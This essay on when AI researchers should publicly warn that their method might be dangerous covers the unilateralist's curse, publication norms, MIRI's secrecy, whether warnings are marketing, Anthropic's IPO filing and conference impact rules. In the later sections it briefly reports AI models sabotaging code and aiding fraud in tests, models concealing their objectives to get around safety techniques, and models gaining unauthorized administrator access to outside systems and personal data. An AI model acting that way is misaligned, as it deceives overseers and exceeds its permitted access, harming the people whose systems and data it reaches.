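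A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that historical experience does not clearly support their principle. People who broke with a consensus have sometimes done great good, and some of them are likely to have been giving warnings, since a danger that everybody already recognizes does not need a warning. The curse is still a reason for the five researchers to find out whether other groups have noticed the same possibility and why they kept quiet. If those groups had good reasons, the team can learn them before it issues a warning. If no other group has looked, their silence is not evidence for or against warning the public.

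### Whether publication helps defenders or attackers

Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to fix them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether this practice suits AI. Their answer depends on what attackers and defenders would have known without the publication, how well each can use the new knowledge, and whether a good defense exists and can spread.

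Software flaws do well on most of these counts. Attackers could often find the flaw themselves, programmers can write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Physical locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Knowledge of uranium enrichment is worse still, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but not defend against one.

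Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are hard to fix. For example, criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone exploited the way people recognize each other by voice, which no software update can change. Detection software may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They do not weigh the other benefits of open science, which may still justify publishing.

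According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a publication most helps people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. They say these people are in the "Goldilocks zone". Code mainly helps less skilled users, while a difficult scientific insight can help almost everyone, including the best researchers.

The framework covers deliberate misuse, and an appendix suggests how to extend it to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers and repairs to the technology itself as the main defense. The two sides are harder to compare for general capability, because the same people are often on both. A company that scaled up the five researchers' method would increase the danger, but it might also employ the people best able to reduce it. It would also be in the Goldilocks zone, since it has the money to use the method but may not have thought of it.

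Whether a defense exists depends on how the method affects safety. For latent reasoning, a new monitoring tool would be somewhat like a software fix, if companies could adopt it without slowing the model down much. If the method makes capable systems cheaper, the defenses are mostly laws, international agreements and a general science of making AI safe. Those take years to develop, while a competent laboratory can test a published method in weeks. The framework's questions are therefore still useful for general capability, but its conclusion about misuse does not necessarily apply.

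A warning need not contain the technical details that worry Shevlane and Dafoe, and they note that a warning is valuable when defenders would otherwise have missed the danger. But they reject the common excuse that a publication adds little because the literature already contains similar work or another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make.

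One warning about an already published method may add almost nothing to the danger. But if every team that suspected its method was powerful published a probability and an explanation, developers could rank the year's papers by those probabilities. The ranking would also help safety researchers, especially if they had no other way to find the important papers. How the harm compares with the benefit depends on how accurate the probabilities are. If teams are poor at judging their own methods, the ranking would not help either group much.

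### Partial success in brain emulation

Some safety projects would help only if they succeeded completely. Whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain into a computer program that thinks and behaves as the person would. Supporters hope this program would have human values from the start. It could then improve its own intelligence and help protect humanity from other kinds of AI.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that research toward brain emulation is harmful by default. Before scientists can copy a whole brain, they will learn how certain cells, circuits or learning rules work, and AI developers could use those discoveries at once. Developers need only the parts that make a system more capable, but an emulation is safe only if it also includes whatever makes a person decent. If researchers use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge, they may get a more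 capable system that is less like a human.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has a 10 percent chance of complete success, worth 100 units of benefit, a 60 percent chance of stopping partway and doing 30 units of harm, and a 30 percent chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 0.10 × 100 − 0.60 × 30 = −8, even though success would do far more good than any one failure would do harm.

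The author considers keeping the project secret until it succeeds, but doubts that such a large effort could avoid leaks for that many years. The author admits to not being an expert in neuroscience and to having formed these opinions recently. The author also thinks few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far because neuroscientists still understand so little. That may be right, but it leaves the argument with little historical support. There is at least commercial interest, as the essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding and a neuroscientist who wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

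A team working on emulation would find it difficult to warn anyone about this danger, because it would have to say that its unfinished results might be useful for building AI, which an AI company would like to know. The team could avoid some of the problem by discussing the whole field, as the essay does, without saying which of its own results looks most useful.

### MIRI's policy of not publishing

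In November 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its research internal. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 update our new research directions* that MIRI would release results only if someone explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and control than today's neural networks.

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought nobody could tell in advance whether such work would also make AI more powerful. He thought MIRI's ideas might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes computations more reliable but no faster. In that case, MIRI should spread them widely. But they might be more like probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to the development of machine learning. Publishing them could then speed up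 the wrong kind of progress, perhaps five or ten years later.

Another reason was that some of the researchers, including Soares, had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. Soares also wanted to save the time it took to explain unfinished ideas, and he doubted that outsiders were getting much from them.

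Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get outside criticism, and to deprive other safety researchers of useful results. He wrote that most of these costs would "probably be paid in full". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment would at least generate data about what happens when an AI research group takes such a step.

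MIRI's leaders later concluded that their alignment research had failed. Secrecy may have contributed by keeping out people who could have seen the mistakes, or the problem may have been too hard. The cause is hard to determine because nobody can compare MIRI with a version of itself that published everything. In 2024 MIRI made policy and communications its top focus. This is compatible with its earlier worry about disclosure, since an organization can warn people about advanced AI in general without revealing which technical ideas it considers most powerful.

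### The costs of self-censorship

Critics of such caution argue that a field can't solve a problem if its members are afraid to discuss large parts of it. Another LessWrong post describes how people on the forum avoid discussing anything that might advance AI. They leave out a paper they consider important, or don't say which ingredients they think AGI still lacks. Errors then spread to related subjects, such as forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which depend on what those ingredients are.

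This is compatible with MIRI's experience that secrecy helped people think, because MIRI's researchers could speak freely within a trusted group, whereas people who censor themselves on a public forum often have no such group. But a closed group loses the help of outsiders who might notice that its best idea is wrong.

One commenter on the request to stop publishing estimated that more than ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safe. If safety researchers were equally talented and all switched to capability work, the commenter argued, they would speed it up by less than 10 percent. If they stopped publishing and safety research slowed by half, the loss would be much larger. The request's author replied that some safety work has had an outsized effect on capabilities. Training with human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, helped OpenAI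 turn a text predictor into a very popular product. The commenter doubted even that example. The calculation is a useful check on the idea that any contribution to capabilities is unacceptable, but it uses averages, and the five researchers worry that their method is an exception.

### When silence gives the secret away

In the spring of 1939, a group of physicists tried to stop the publication of new results on nuclear fission, which they feared might lead to a bomb. Leading American and British scientists agreed to keep their results private. Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist, refused, apparently because an American journal had published a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, reports that publication then continued for about another year, although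 some authors held back papers. One refusal was enough to defeat the plan, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

Censorship became more effective after 1940, and the absence of papers then became a clue that secret research was under way. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one too. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Spies might have started the Soviet project without him, so the missing papers were not its sole cause.

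Open attempts at suppression can reveal even more. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, and many readers took the lawsuit as a sign that the article was at least partly right. But such stories may make secrecy seem to backfire more often than it does. Nonlinear notes that writers keep repeating the same ten or so examples, while successful suppression leaves nothing to report.

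Flyorov noticed the gap because he knew the field and expected the papers to continue. A large AI laboratory that has published on latent reasoning for years and suddenly stops would give its competitors a similar clue. The five researchers have no such record, so nobody will find it strange if they publish their method without discussing its risks, especially since most machine learning papers don't discuss risks either.

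## How to tell a risk warning from promotion

If the five researchers mention a danger, some readers will read the warning as promotion. Only a powerful method can contribute to dangerous general intelligence, so a team that says "our work may be dangerous" also implies that its work may be extremely valuable.

### The marketing objection

A company can profit from such a warning in several ways. Investors learn that its product might transform the economy. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer an employer that shares the worry. Officials may ask the company for advice and then write rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. As a writer for Flux put it, builders sacrifice far less by calling attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm their products already do. If the warning names no date, nobody can show that it was wrong.

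Anthropic's history fits this account. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and that they quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars. A commentary on the website The State of AI says the company's willingness to name the danger is part of its brand. It adds that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who later publicly attacked the company, had joined because of its reputation for safety.

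The objection was first aimed at critics of technology rather than at companies. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, described in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) writers who accept a company's extravagant claims about its product but call it terrible instead of wonderful. He called this "criti-hype". Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that it is amazingly good at making people buy things, and a critic who warns of a "mind-control ray" confirms the sales pitch. A Vice podcast with Vinsel extended the idea to predictions that AI will destroy humanity.

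Unlike the critics Vinsel had in mind, AI companies own the products they hype. In June 2026, the timing of Anthropic's warning about recursive self-improvement made people suspicious. On June 1, the company announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). Three days later, it published the warning, with an offer to slow down if its rivals did.

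Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied that Anthropic wanted people to talk about an option it did not plan to take. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, he called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric", perfectly timed for the share sale. According to Futurism, he also called the post a "bait and switch" because it raised the fear of losing control of AI but showed only faster coding under human control.

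David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked Anthropic's conduct. "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you," he wrote in a post that Outlook Business quotes. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning an attempt to get rules that would slow its rivals. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic rejects the charge.

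These complaints need different evidence. Readers can check Marcus's "bait and switch" charge against the post. The charge is fair about the figures on code, but it leaves out the tests of Claude's research judgment. Sacks's complaint that Anthropic builds what it fears is more serious if the danger is real. To support the charge of regulatory capture, he would have to show that the rules Anthropic wants would hurt its rivals more than Anthropic. Futurism notes that a pause in June would have cemented Anthropic's lead. That shows a motive, but not that the company acted on it.

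Anthropic's record gives the skeptics some support. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. According to Nolan, Jared Kaplan said that stopping while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". This argument would be convenient for a company that only pretended to worry, but a worried company in a race might also believe it.

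### Sincere employees and mixed motives

On September 8, 2026, Coxon wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is over. Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment reposted the message and agreed that the belief was sincere. Later that month, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

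This is good evidence that some employees are afraid. Coxon's testimony is especially hard to explain as marketing for Anthropic, since it accused the company of acting irresponsibly. But sincere employees can be wrong, and people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs at a company known for worrying about it, so their agreement is weaker evidence of danger than agreement among randomly chosen engineers would be. Even if employees are sincere, the company may consider its share price when deciding when and how to publicize their fears.

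A warning may be true even if the developers who issue it have a motive to do so, but the motive reduces how much readers can learn from hearing it. Suppose readers think a method has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, and that its developers would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if it were dangerous and 0.8 if it were not. The warning multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the chance rises only to about 2.2 percent. If the developers would warn about a harmless method with a probability of only 0.1, the warning multiplies the odds by nine, and the chance rises to about 15.5 percent. When developers benefit from a warning whether or not it is true, readers should mostly ignore the fact that they issued it and examine the evidence that comes with it.

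The broader claim that talk of extinction drives investment may also have cause and effect reversed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted money to the field, and the resulting faster development alarmed more people. This fits the surge of interest after 2022, though Sam Altman's testimony suggests that warnings helped the leading laboratories get started years earlier.

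Some critics add that the danger is hypothetical and so deserves little attention. In line with the decision rule, *Big bang, low bar* answers that a severe enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Promoters can use this argument too, because it makes even a tiny probability sound important.

### When a warning is costly enough to be informative

Sincere speakers can prove themselves by doing something that a promoter would find unprofitable. Economists call this a costly signal. Let K be the cost of the action, R what anyone would earn from the resulting publicity and trust, and D the value that a sincere speaker places on the harm the action prevents. A promoter cares only about R, so the action separates the two when

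R < K ≤ R + D.

Suppose that delaying a product costs 5 units and earns 2 in good publicity. A promoter would lose 3 and refuse. A developer who thinks the delay prevents 10 units of harm comes out 7 ahead and delays. If the publicity were worth 8, both would delay, and observers could not tell them apart. If the delay cost 20, neither would, so refusing to make a very large sacrifice does not prove that a developer is insincere.

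A blog post usually fails this test because K is close to zero. It is more informative if it includes figures that employees or auditors could expose as false, because lying then carries a risk. Coxon risked more by posting than a company would, because few employers like to be accused of gambling with people's lives. But the post drew more than 150 million views, and some people value that kind of attention.

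Delays are hard to judge. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because of concerns about safety. But OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, so it probably gave up little by waiting. Anthropic did give something up when it delayed training its next model by six weeks, but its shares rose about 7 percent the morning the delay was reported. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the delay. Even one percentage point of it would be worth more than $10 billion, because the company is worth over a trillion dollars.

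Withholding a finished model seems to be a stronger sign that a risk warning is sincere. Anthropic did not release its Mythos model between February and June 2026, forgoing possible sales and giving rivals time to catch up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the decision probably gave up much of a several-month lead. But that estimate is his own, and critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 had already argued that withholding a model can create hype.

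The five researchers have no product to delay, but they could publish a negative result. For example, they might train their method with ten times as much compute and find that most of its advantage disappears. A promoter would not want to publish this, because it would make the method look less powerful. If the researchers still had some reason to worry, readers could take the remaining warning more seriously.

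The negative result must concern capability. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that Anthropic's research has shown advanced AI systems sabotaging code, assisting fraud and manipulating information in controlled tests. Such findings embarrass a company that markets itself as trustworthy, but they can also make its models seem impressively capable.

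### Anthropic's stock-offering documents

A company that sells shares to the American public must file an S-1, a registration statement that describes the main risks to the investment. Investors can sue if it contains important falsehoods or omissions. A warning in an S-1 might therefore seem more trustworthy than one in a blog post, and The State of AI makes this argument about Anthropic.

Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2. The company warns that highly advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponize them or let them operate with great autonomy. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that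 the company also admits models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well their goals match what it intends "may decline as a result". The company also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

The length of a risk section is a poor measure of its candor. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400, though few people think quantum computers threaten humanity's survival. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

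Legal incentives also favor listing too many risks. A company can be sued for omitting a danger that later materializes, but mentioning one that never does rarely causes it any trouble. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, told Hindustan Times that once the regulator has cleared the disclosures, they limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. A promoter with a careful lawyer would therefore include the sentence about existential risk too. In the formula, K may even be negative, because the warning provides some legal protection.

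Legal liability makes specific facts in the filing more credible. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic could face legal claims if it invented or distorted such an incident. A statement that AI "could" cause extinction is legally much safer because no investor could show it was false.

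The filing also provides some evidence against the objection that risk warnings are marketing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes it for mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating the problem of controlling AI's goals as fairly ordinary, and trying to sound like a normal company's filing. If fear of extinction sold shares, Anthropic had good reason to emphasize it in this document. Instead, Anthropic told investors about AI's power directly, predicting that AI would change the economy more than electricity or the internet had.

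Marcus found the amended filing candid "to some degree", but the passage he quoted in *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO* (2026) was about rising costs and slowing growth. He did not want the shares, but other investors did. Anthropic sold them for $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they ended their first day of trading, November 19, at $97.17. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the offering and a private sale to other companies together raised about $107 billion. The warnings did not prevent a record sale, but it is impossible to tell whether they helped it, because Anthropic never made the same offering without them.

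### What experiments show about audiences

Another common charge is that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

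Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, ratings in the third experiment rose by 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that just missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is fairly strong evidence that reading such warnings doesn't make people stop caring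 about bias or lost jobs.

Warnings about one risk could still distract institutions from other problems, even though a reader can worry about two things at once. A foundation, for example, can't spend the same dollar on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open how warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

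The results on capability partly support the marketing objection, since warnings did make AI seem more able to do something extraordinary. But believing that AI can cause a disaster is different from wanting to buy or invest in it, and may lead people to want restrictions that would hurt the company. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of Americans, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support regulating it, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These are correlations, so they don't show that a warning would change anyone's view of regulation.

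Warnings of extinction may also do little to get the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such messages have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. The researchers, who tested their conclusions on 1,063 people, report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Fortune's reporter had a similar complaint about Coxon's post, which she thought left the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

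None of these studies settles how readers would judge a warning from the five researchers. Hoes and Gilardi used news headlines about AI in general, and did not vary who gave the warning or what that person stood to gain. They also measured opinions after a single exposure, so their results don't show how trust changes after a false alarm, such as the failed forecast about HRM.

A better experiment would give everyone the same warning about the same method but attribute it to different sources: a company about to sell shares, an employee who has just resigned or an unknown academic team. Only some versions would state the chance that the method fails. Participants would rate the danger, the method's power and the speaker's honesty, and decide how much of a small sum to invest. Some would then learn that the method had failed, before everyone read a second warning. Repeating the experiment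 with investors and AI developers, whom promotion is supposed to attract, would matter more than adding members of the public.

### A checklist for a warning without hype

People can exaggerate a danger they sincerely fear, or describe one accurately while selling something. Readers can seldom tell what a speaker believes, but they can check whether a statement goes beyond its evidence. The five researchers could make this check easier by doing the following.

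1. Put the evidence before the implication. The puzzle scores, and a comparison at equal compute and with the same data, should come before any mention of general intelligence. A reader who rejects the implication can then still use the evidence.

2. State the chance that the method fails. "We think there is a 98 percent chance that this will not matter" gives a very different impression from "this could change everything", although the same person could believe both. The team should also say whether the number comes from measurements or is a guess.

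3. Name a test that could refute the concern. The team might promise to withdraw the warning if the advantage over an ordinary network disappears at ten times the compute. If it can't afford the test, it can still say what result would change its mind. The HRM forecast had a deadline and conditions, which is why anyone can now say that it failed, although some of the conditions were too easy to meet.

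4. Report known weaknesses where readers will see them. Anthropic's June post gave the less flattering comparison of Claude's research judgment in a footnote, which many readers must have missed. The five researchers should say next to their scores that they have never tried the method on language.

5. Disclose the speaker's interests, such as shares in a company, a patent application or a search for investors. Researchers without money at stake may still gain citations or a better job if people think their method is important.

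A promoter can easily complete most of this list. Disclosing an interest takes little effort, and even a 98 percent chance of failure may not discourage investors who are used to backing long shots. The third item, naming a result that would prove the team wrong, is the hardest to fake. If anyone with enough computing power produces that result, the team has to withdraw the warning or explain in public why it won't.

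## What a research paper should say about risk

Small teams rarely have a press office, so the obvious place for a warning is the paper itself. The five researchers would probably submit theirs to one of the large machine learning conferences. Since 2020, the organizers of these conferences have experimented with rules on what authors must say about the consequences of their work. Under the current rules, the paper could appear without mentioning that its method might contribute to general intelligence.

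### From a required section to a checklist

In 2018 Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do. The *Call For Papers* for the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, similarly required every author to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, covering "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", good and bad. The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit.

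The organizers gave mixed signals about how much the statement mattered. The call allowed them to reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, but they promised on their FAQ page that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) quotes another answer from that page, which allowed authors to write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". So from the beginning, NeurIPS exempted the kind of method that general-intelligence researchers hope to find.

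The requirement lasted one year. The 2021 program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, replaced the separate section with a checklist that also covered reproducibility and research ethics. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "n/a" to questions such as whether they had discussed potential negative impacts on society. A "no" was not grounds for rejection, and the chairs promised to tell reviewers to reward candor. But any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit to nine pages to make room for it, though as Ashurst and colleagues point out, authors could use the extra page for something else.

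*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) describes the 2021 impact statement as encouraged but no longer required. The checklist question later became weaker too, and by 2023 it began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", according to Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). Someone with a new general learning method could easily decide that answering it was not appropriate.

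### What authors wrote in 2020

The 2020 requirement left an unusually complete record of what AI researchers write when they have to discuss consequences. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to decide which authors had opted out. About 10 percent had. The shortest statement was "Not applicable", and the average length was 169 words.

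Authors opted out in 25 percent of theory papers and 24 percent of optimization papers, but in only 2 percent of papers about applications. The exemption would lead one to expect this, but it means authors said least about work far from any product, which can include methods that make every later model cheaper to train.

The statements leaned positive. On average, each contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", along with 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can say a method could help hospitals without using any of those words. They also cite a survey of only 50 authors, in which most had spent less than two hours on their statement and nearly half had spent less than one.

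For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read a random sample of 300 statements. Nanayakkara sorted passages into themes, which all three discussed regularly, and they stopped when further statements added little. Efficiency was the most common theme they counted, appearing in 30 percent of statements. Bias appeared in 24 percent, robustness and reliability in 21 percent, privacy in 19 percent, interpretability in 10 percent and wider access to technology in 6 percent.

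A method can affect safety by being more efficient or by widening access, but authors mostly presented both as benefits. They said efficient methods would save time, money or energy. One team hoped its work would let volunteers train models on a scale that only large corporations could then afford. A paper on image generation was an exception, noting that easier access would also help people misuse the technology. Six years later, HRM-Text's developers also described their low training cost as a benefit.

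Nanayakkara and colleagues report no category of impact about more general AI, its earlier arrival or a loss of human control. Some authors may have raised these subjects, since the researchers counted only selected themes, but such mentions can't have been common. About 10 percent of statements mentioned when consequences might occur or whether the work would speed something up, and these seldom did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones.

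Some of the warnings could have appeared in almost any paper. One team wrote that every reinforcement learning method might have military uses, and that its own was "no exception". Another argued that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse AI because it improved existing capabilities without adding a radically new one. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this kind of defense.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Some of its authors had worked mainly on these questions. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Arguably the paper's largest effect was to convince other laboratories that much bigger models were worth building, which none of those topics covers. So even a team with time, staff and good intentions can miss the main consequence of a general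 method if it works through only the usual topics.

The exercise probably didn't change much research. Some surveyed authors who supported the requirement valued the thinking it made them do, and 16 percent of all respondents had sought outside help. But Nanayakkara and colleagues infer that most authors wrote their statements near the end of a project, partly because NeurIPS had announced the rule so late. Both studies cover a single year in which authors had few examples to follow, so they are better evidence about that version of the rule than about what a well-designed one could achieve.

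### The current rules

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook does not require a section on broader impacts. Authors should consider possible harm and may discuss it anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. They must also complete a checklist, and NeurIPS rejects papers without one before review. The tenth question on the checklist is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts on society. Authors should answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" with a sentence or two of justification, and NeurIPS publishes the answers with the paper.

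ICML, another of the largest conferences, still requires a statement, which goes in its own section at the end of the paper and does not count toward the page limit. But for its 2026 meeting, ICML supplied a stock text that authors could copy word for word. It says that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML meant the text for papers whose implications are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". It encouraged authors to consider whether they had more to say, and pointed out that the stock text would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper for ethics review.

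ICLR, the third of these conferences, recommends an ethics statement of up to a page for its 2027 meeting if authors think their work raises ethical questions. In its Code of Ethics, which is more demanding, ICLR expects researchers to give the appropriate parties "full disclosure of all pertinent system capabilities, limitations, and potential problems", and to report signs of risks that might result in harm. ICLR last reviewed the code in August 2020.

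ICLR requires a section on how authors used AI, and its template includes a sample disclosure. The five researchers would have to include this section, but they would not have to discuss whether their paper might help someone build more powerful AI.

A paper like HRM-Text could also go to a language-processing conference. Several of these conferences use ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and calls for a discussion of potential impacts and limitations. A company that posts its paper online without submitting it anywhere doesn't have to follow any of these rules.

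### Why general methods slip through

NeurIPS says authors should point out any "direct path" from their work to a harmful application. A team that improves image generators might mention that its work could be used to make fake videos, but a team with a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks need not mention that it could help people train fake-video models faster. ICML's *Research Ethics* makes a similar exception for general-purpose methods that others apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways", and says authors need not address such risks comprehensively.

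This is sensible for ordinary misuse. Almost any improvement in training could help someone make fake videos, and repeating that in thousands of papers would inform nobody. But the organizers are using a paper's distance from an application to judge whether its authors have anything specific to say, which is a poor guide for general methods. The transformer paper, for example, offered no direct path to a harmful application.

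General methods do most of their harm or good through other people's later work, which makes responsibility easy to pass on. The inventors of an architecture can leave the consequences to whoever trains a large model with it, and the company that trains the model can treat the architecture as already available to everyone. This is the composition problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone described, except that here the researchers may already suspect what their method could become part of.

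The list of harms in the NeurIPS Code of Ethics doesn't help such a team. It covers safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception, the environment, human rights and bias. Under safety, NeurIPS asks authors to consider foreseeable ways their technology could injure or kill people, including through side effects. Contributing to dangerous general AI could fit under that heading, but the list does not mention it, and an author in a hurry is unlikely to think of it.

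NeurIPS is more willing to consider an unproven method's promise. In April 2026 it described a category called "Concept & Feasibility", for highly novel ideas with a high potential reward and a scope "beyond what can be validated in a single paper". The five researchers' method might qualify, but they would have to persuade reviewers that it could be extremely valuable before anyone could show that it worked. If their argument persuaded reviewers, it would also be strong enough to support a paragraph about what else would happen if the method worked.

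Readers learn almost nothing from ICML's stock text. Suppose that 2 percent of papers describe a safety-relevant method, and that authors use the text in 90 percent of those papers and 95 percent of the others. A reader who finds the text in a paper should lower their estimate of the chance that its method is safety-relevant from 2 percent to about 1.9 percent. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever worried and unworried authors copy the text at nearly the same rate.

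A better rule would depend on the size of the claim. Authors who say that their method cuts the cost of a capable model a hundredfold, or lets models do something new, should discuss the specific consequences of that claim. Authors who save 3 percent of compute could keep the stock text. Some would tone down their claims to avoid writing a paragraph, but that would do little harm. The rule would still miss papers whose authors do not realize what they have found, probably including the paper that introduced the transformer.

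### Two templates

Outside the conferences, two groups have proposed fuller procedures. In 2021 Partnership on AI published six recommendations. It asked individual researchers to disclose more about their work, including its possible harmful consequences. It asked research leaders to review those consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify them. It also asked conferences and journals to make a paper's treatment of its consequences part of peer review, and to set up a separate process for evaluating risky papers.

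Ashurst and colleagues found that the 2020 requirement gave authors little reason to do more than the minimum, a weakness that the advice to commend people addresses. It is hard to say how much influence the recommendations had. NeurIPS had already started its separate ethics reviews in 2020, so those did not result from Partnership on AI's recommendations. The reading list in the current NeurIPS handbook does include another Partnership on AI guide, on synthetic media.

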